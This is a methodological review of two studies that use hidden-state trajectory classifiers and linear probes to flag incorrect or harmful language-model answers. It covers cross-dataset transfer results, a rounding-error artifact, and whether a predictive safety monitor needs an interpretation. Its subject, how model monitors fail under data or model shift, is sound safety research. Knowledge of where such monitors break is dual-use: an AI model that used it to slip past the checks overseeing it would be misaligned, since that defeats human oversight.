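The important test was whether the classifier transferred to other datasets. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on the eight others. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on a single hidden state from the middle layer. These are the average accuracies on the other datasets for Llama-3.1-8B.

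| Training dataset | Linear probe | Trajectory classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 59.2% | 64.9% |
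| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50.6% | 53.0% |

The trajectory classifier is ahead in every row, by 5.7 points on average, but the individual results are less favourable. The linear probe won 26 of the 64 transfers from one dataset to another, once by more than 16 points, although the paper calls such differences marginal. Nearly nine-tenths of the trajectory classifier's total advantage comes from two test datasets, BoolQ and StoryCloze (where the task is to pick the right ending for a story). All 26 of the linear probe's wins are among the 49 transfers to the other seven datasets, where the trajectory classifier's average advantage is 0.8 points.

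It is also strange that the classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, when the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. The format or wording of the answers might reveal which ones are correct. A control given the candidate answers without the questions would show how much of the transfer depends on wording.

The order of the steps seems to carry information, because a network that received the same displacement vectors without their order did 4 to 6 points worse on other datasets. There is less evidence for using displacements instead of the hidden states themselves. Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting neighbouring layers removes the fixed content of the words and leaves the processing. Displacements transferred 7 points better than raw hidden states after training on OpenBookQA, but 4 points worse after training on ARC-Challenge, and there was almost no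 difference with ARC-Easy.

### Prediction, exploration and explanation

Whether a search without a theory is sound depends on the researcher's aim, and the two studies contain examples of three aims.

A metric used for prediction has to help with cases that nobody has labelled yet. The researcher fixes the whole procedure, including the layer, pooling, features and classifier, then tests it on data gathered the way future data will be. The procedure should also beat the simplest alternative, such as the token count or a single probe reading. If the test data is fresh, it doesn't matter how many features the researcher tried beforehand. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' current results on harmful answers meet most of these conditions, while their cross-validated results in mathematics did not.

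Exploration can meet a lower standard because it produces ideas to test. In their draft, Chrabąszcz and colleagues examined which features the classifiers relied on most. For harmful answers, these features described where the series ended up, such as its last value. For mathematics, they described how much the series fluctuated. The two top-ten lists had no feature in common. This is a useful lead, and reporting it requires only a full account of what they computed. The method they used (SHAP) divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs, so the result describes the classifier and is not yet a finding about how models reason. When several features are near-copies, SHAP can also assign the credit to any of them.

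An explanation of why a metric is related to an outcome has to be more than plausible. The same draft reported that probes using average pooling did no better than guessing, while those using max pooling scored above 0.9. A rounding error caused the gap. The average-pooling probes compared two scores in the thousands that differed by about 1, in a number format where neighbouring values of that size are 8 to 16 apart. With a more precise format, average pooling did almost as well as max pooling. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had suggested that a harmful intention shows up strongly at only a few tokens, so that a maximum preserves it and an average dilutes it. That explanation was plausible, and the gap would have passed any significance test.

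New data would not have exposed the mistake, because the same rounding error would have appeared there. A test for which the explanations predict different results could have exposed it. If averaging dilutes a brief signal, the loss should be small in short texts and grow with length. If rounding is the cause, averaging should fail in short texts too. Interventions and known-answer tests also help distinguish between explanations, so they are necessary for explaining a result but not for prediction.

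Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier does not supply an explanation either, because the geometric features it learns remain implicit. They suggest using it to find the layers and tokens where an answer goes wrong, then changing the network at those points to see what happens. That would be a reasonable way to get from prediction to explanation.

### Does a metric that predicts well need an interpretation?

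There is a strong case that nobody needs to know what a metric measures if it keeps working on new data. Engineers often use indicators they can't fully explain, and requiring an interpretation first could delay a useful safety monitor for years. The interpretation could also be wrong, while a score on new data is hard to dispute.

It is difficult to decide what counts as "new" data. Gemma-4-12B's single probe reading had an AUROC of 0.86 on unseen answers from the collection used to train the probe, which passes the usual standard. On Aegis its AUROC was 0.31, so harmless answers tended to get higher readings than harmful ones. Both collections consist of safety prompts, and the second result could not be predicted from the first. The AUROC of the trajectory features fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.80, but the same kind of features failed when the mathematics dataset changed.

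Transfer to a different model is harder still, and neither study tests it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their seven models, and Damirchi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of theirs. The classifiers in the second study can't be transferred without further work between models whose hidden states have different lengths. Results for several models usefully show that the recipe works repeatedly, but a company that updates its model can't assume the old classifier still works and has to follow the recipe again with new labels.

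More varied testing makes a metric more trustworthy, but it doesn't remove the need for interpretation. Defenders of pure prediction can argue that it does, since a metric that worked on thirty quite different datasets would give us some reason to trust it on the next one. The 112 combinations are likewise worth more than any single result. However, the next dataset may differ in a way that none of the thirty did, and we need some idea of what the metric depends on to decide whether it does.

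Even a partial interpretation can help us predict where a metric will fail. If we know only that a metric follows length, we can expect it to fail or reverse wherever correct answers are longer than incorrect ones, and we can check that before using it. A full account of the mechanism would tell us more, but it wouldn't guarantee transfer, since restricted loss came from a well-understood mechanism and still failed to give early warning on the parity task.

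So the claim holds as long as the model and the source of the data stay the same, or someone keeps checking. A small sample can be enough for a check. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, chance moves the AUROC of a useless metric by only about 0.06, so a fall from 0.86 to 0.31 would be unmistakable. Finding the harmful answers takes more work. If they make up 5% of the total, someone has to label about 1,000 answers to find 50, and do it again after each change to the model or its users.
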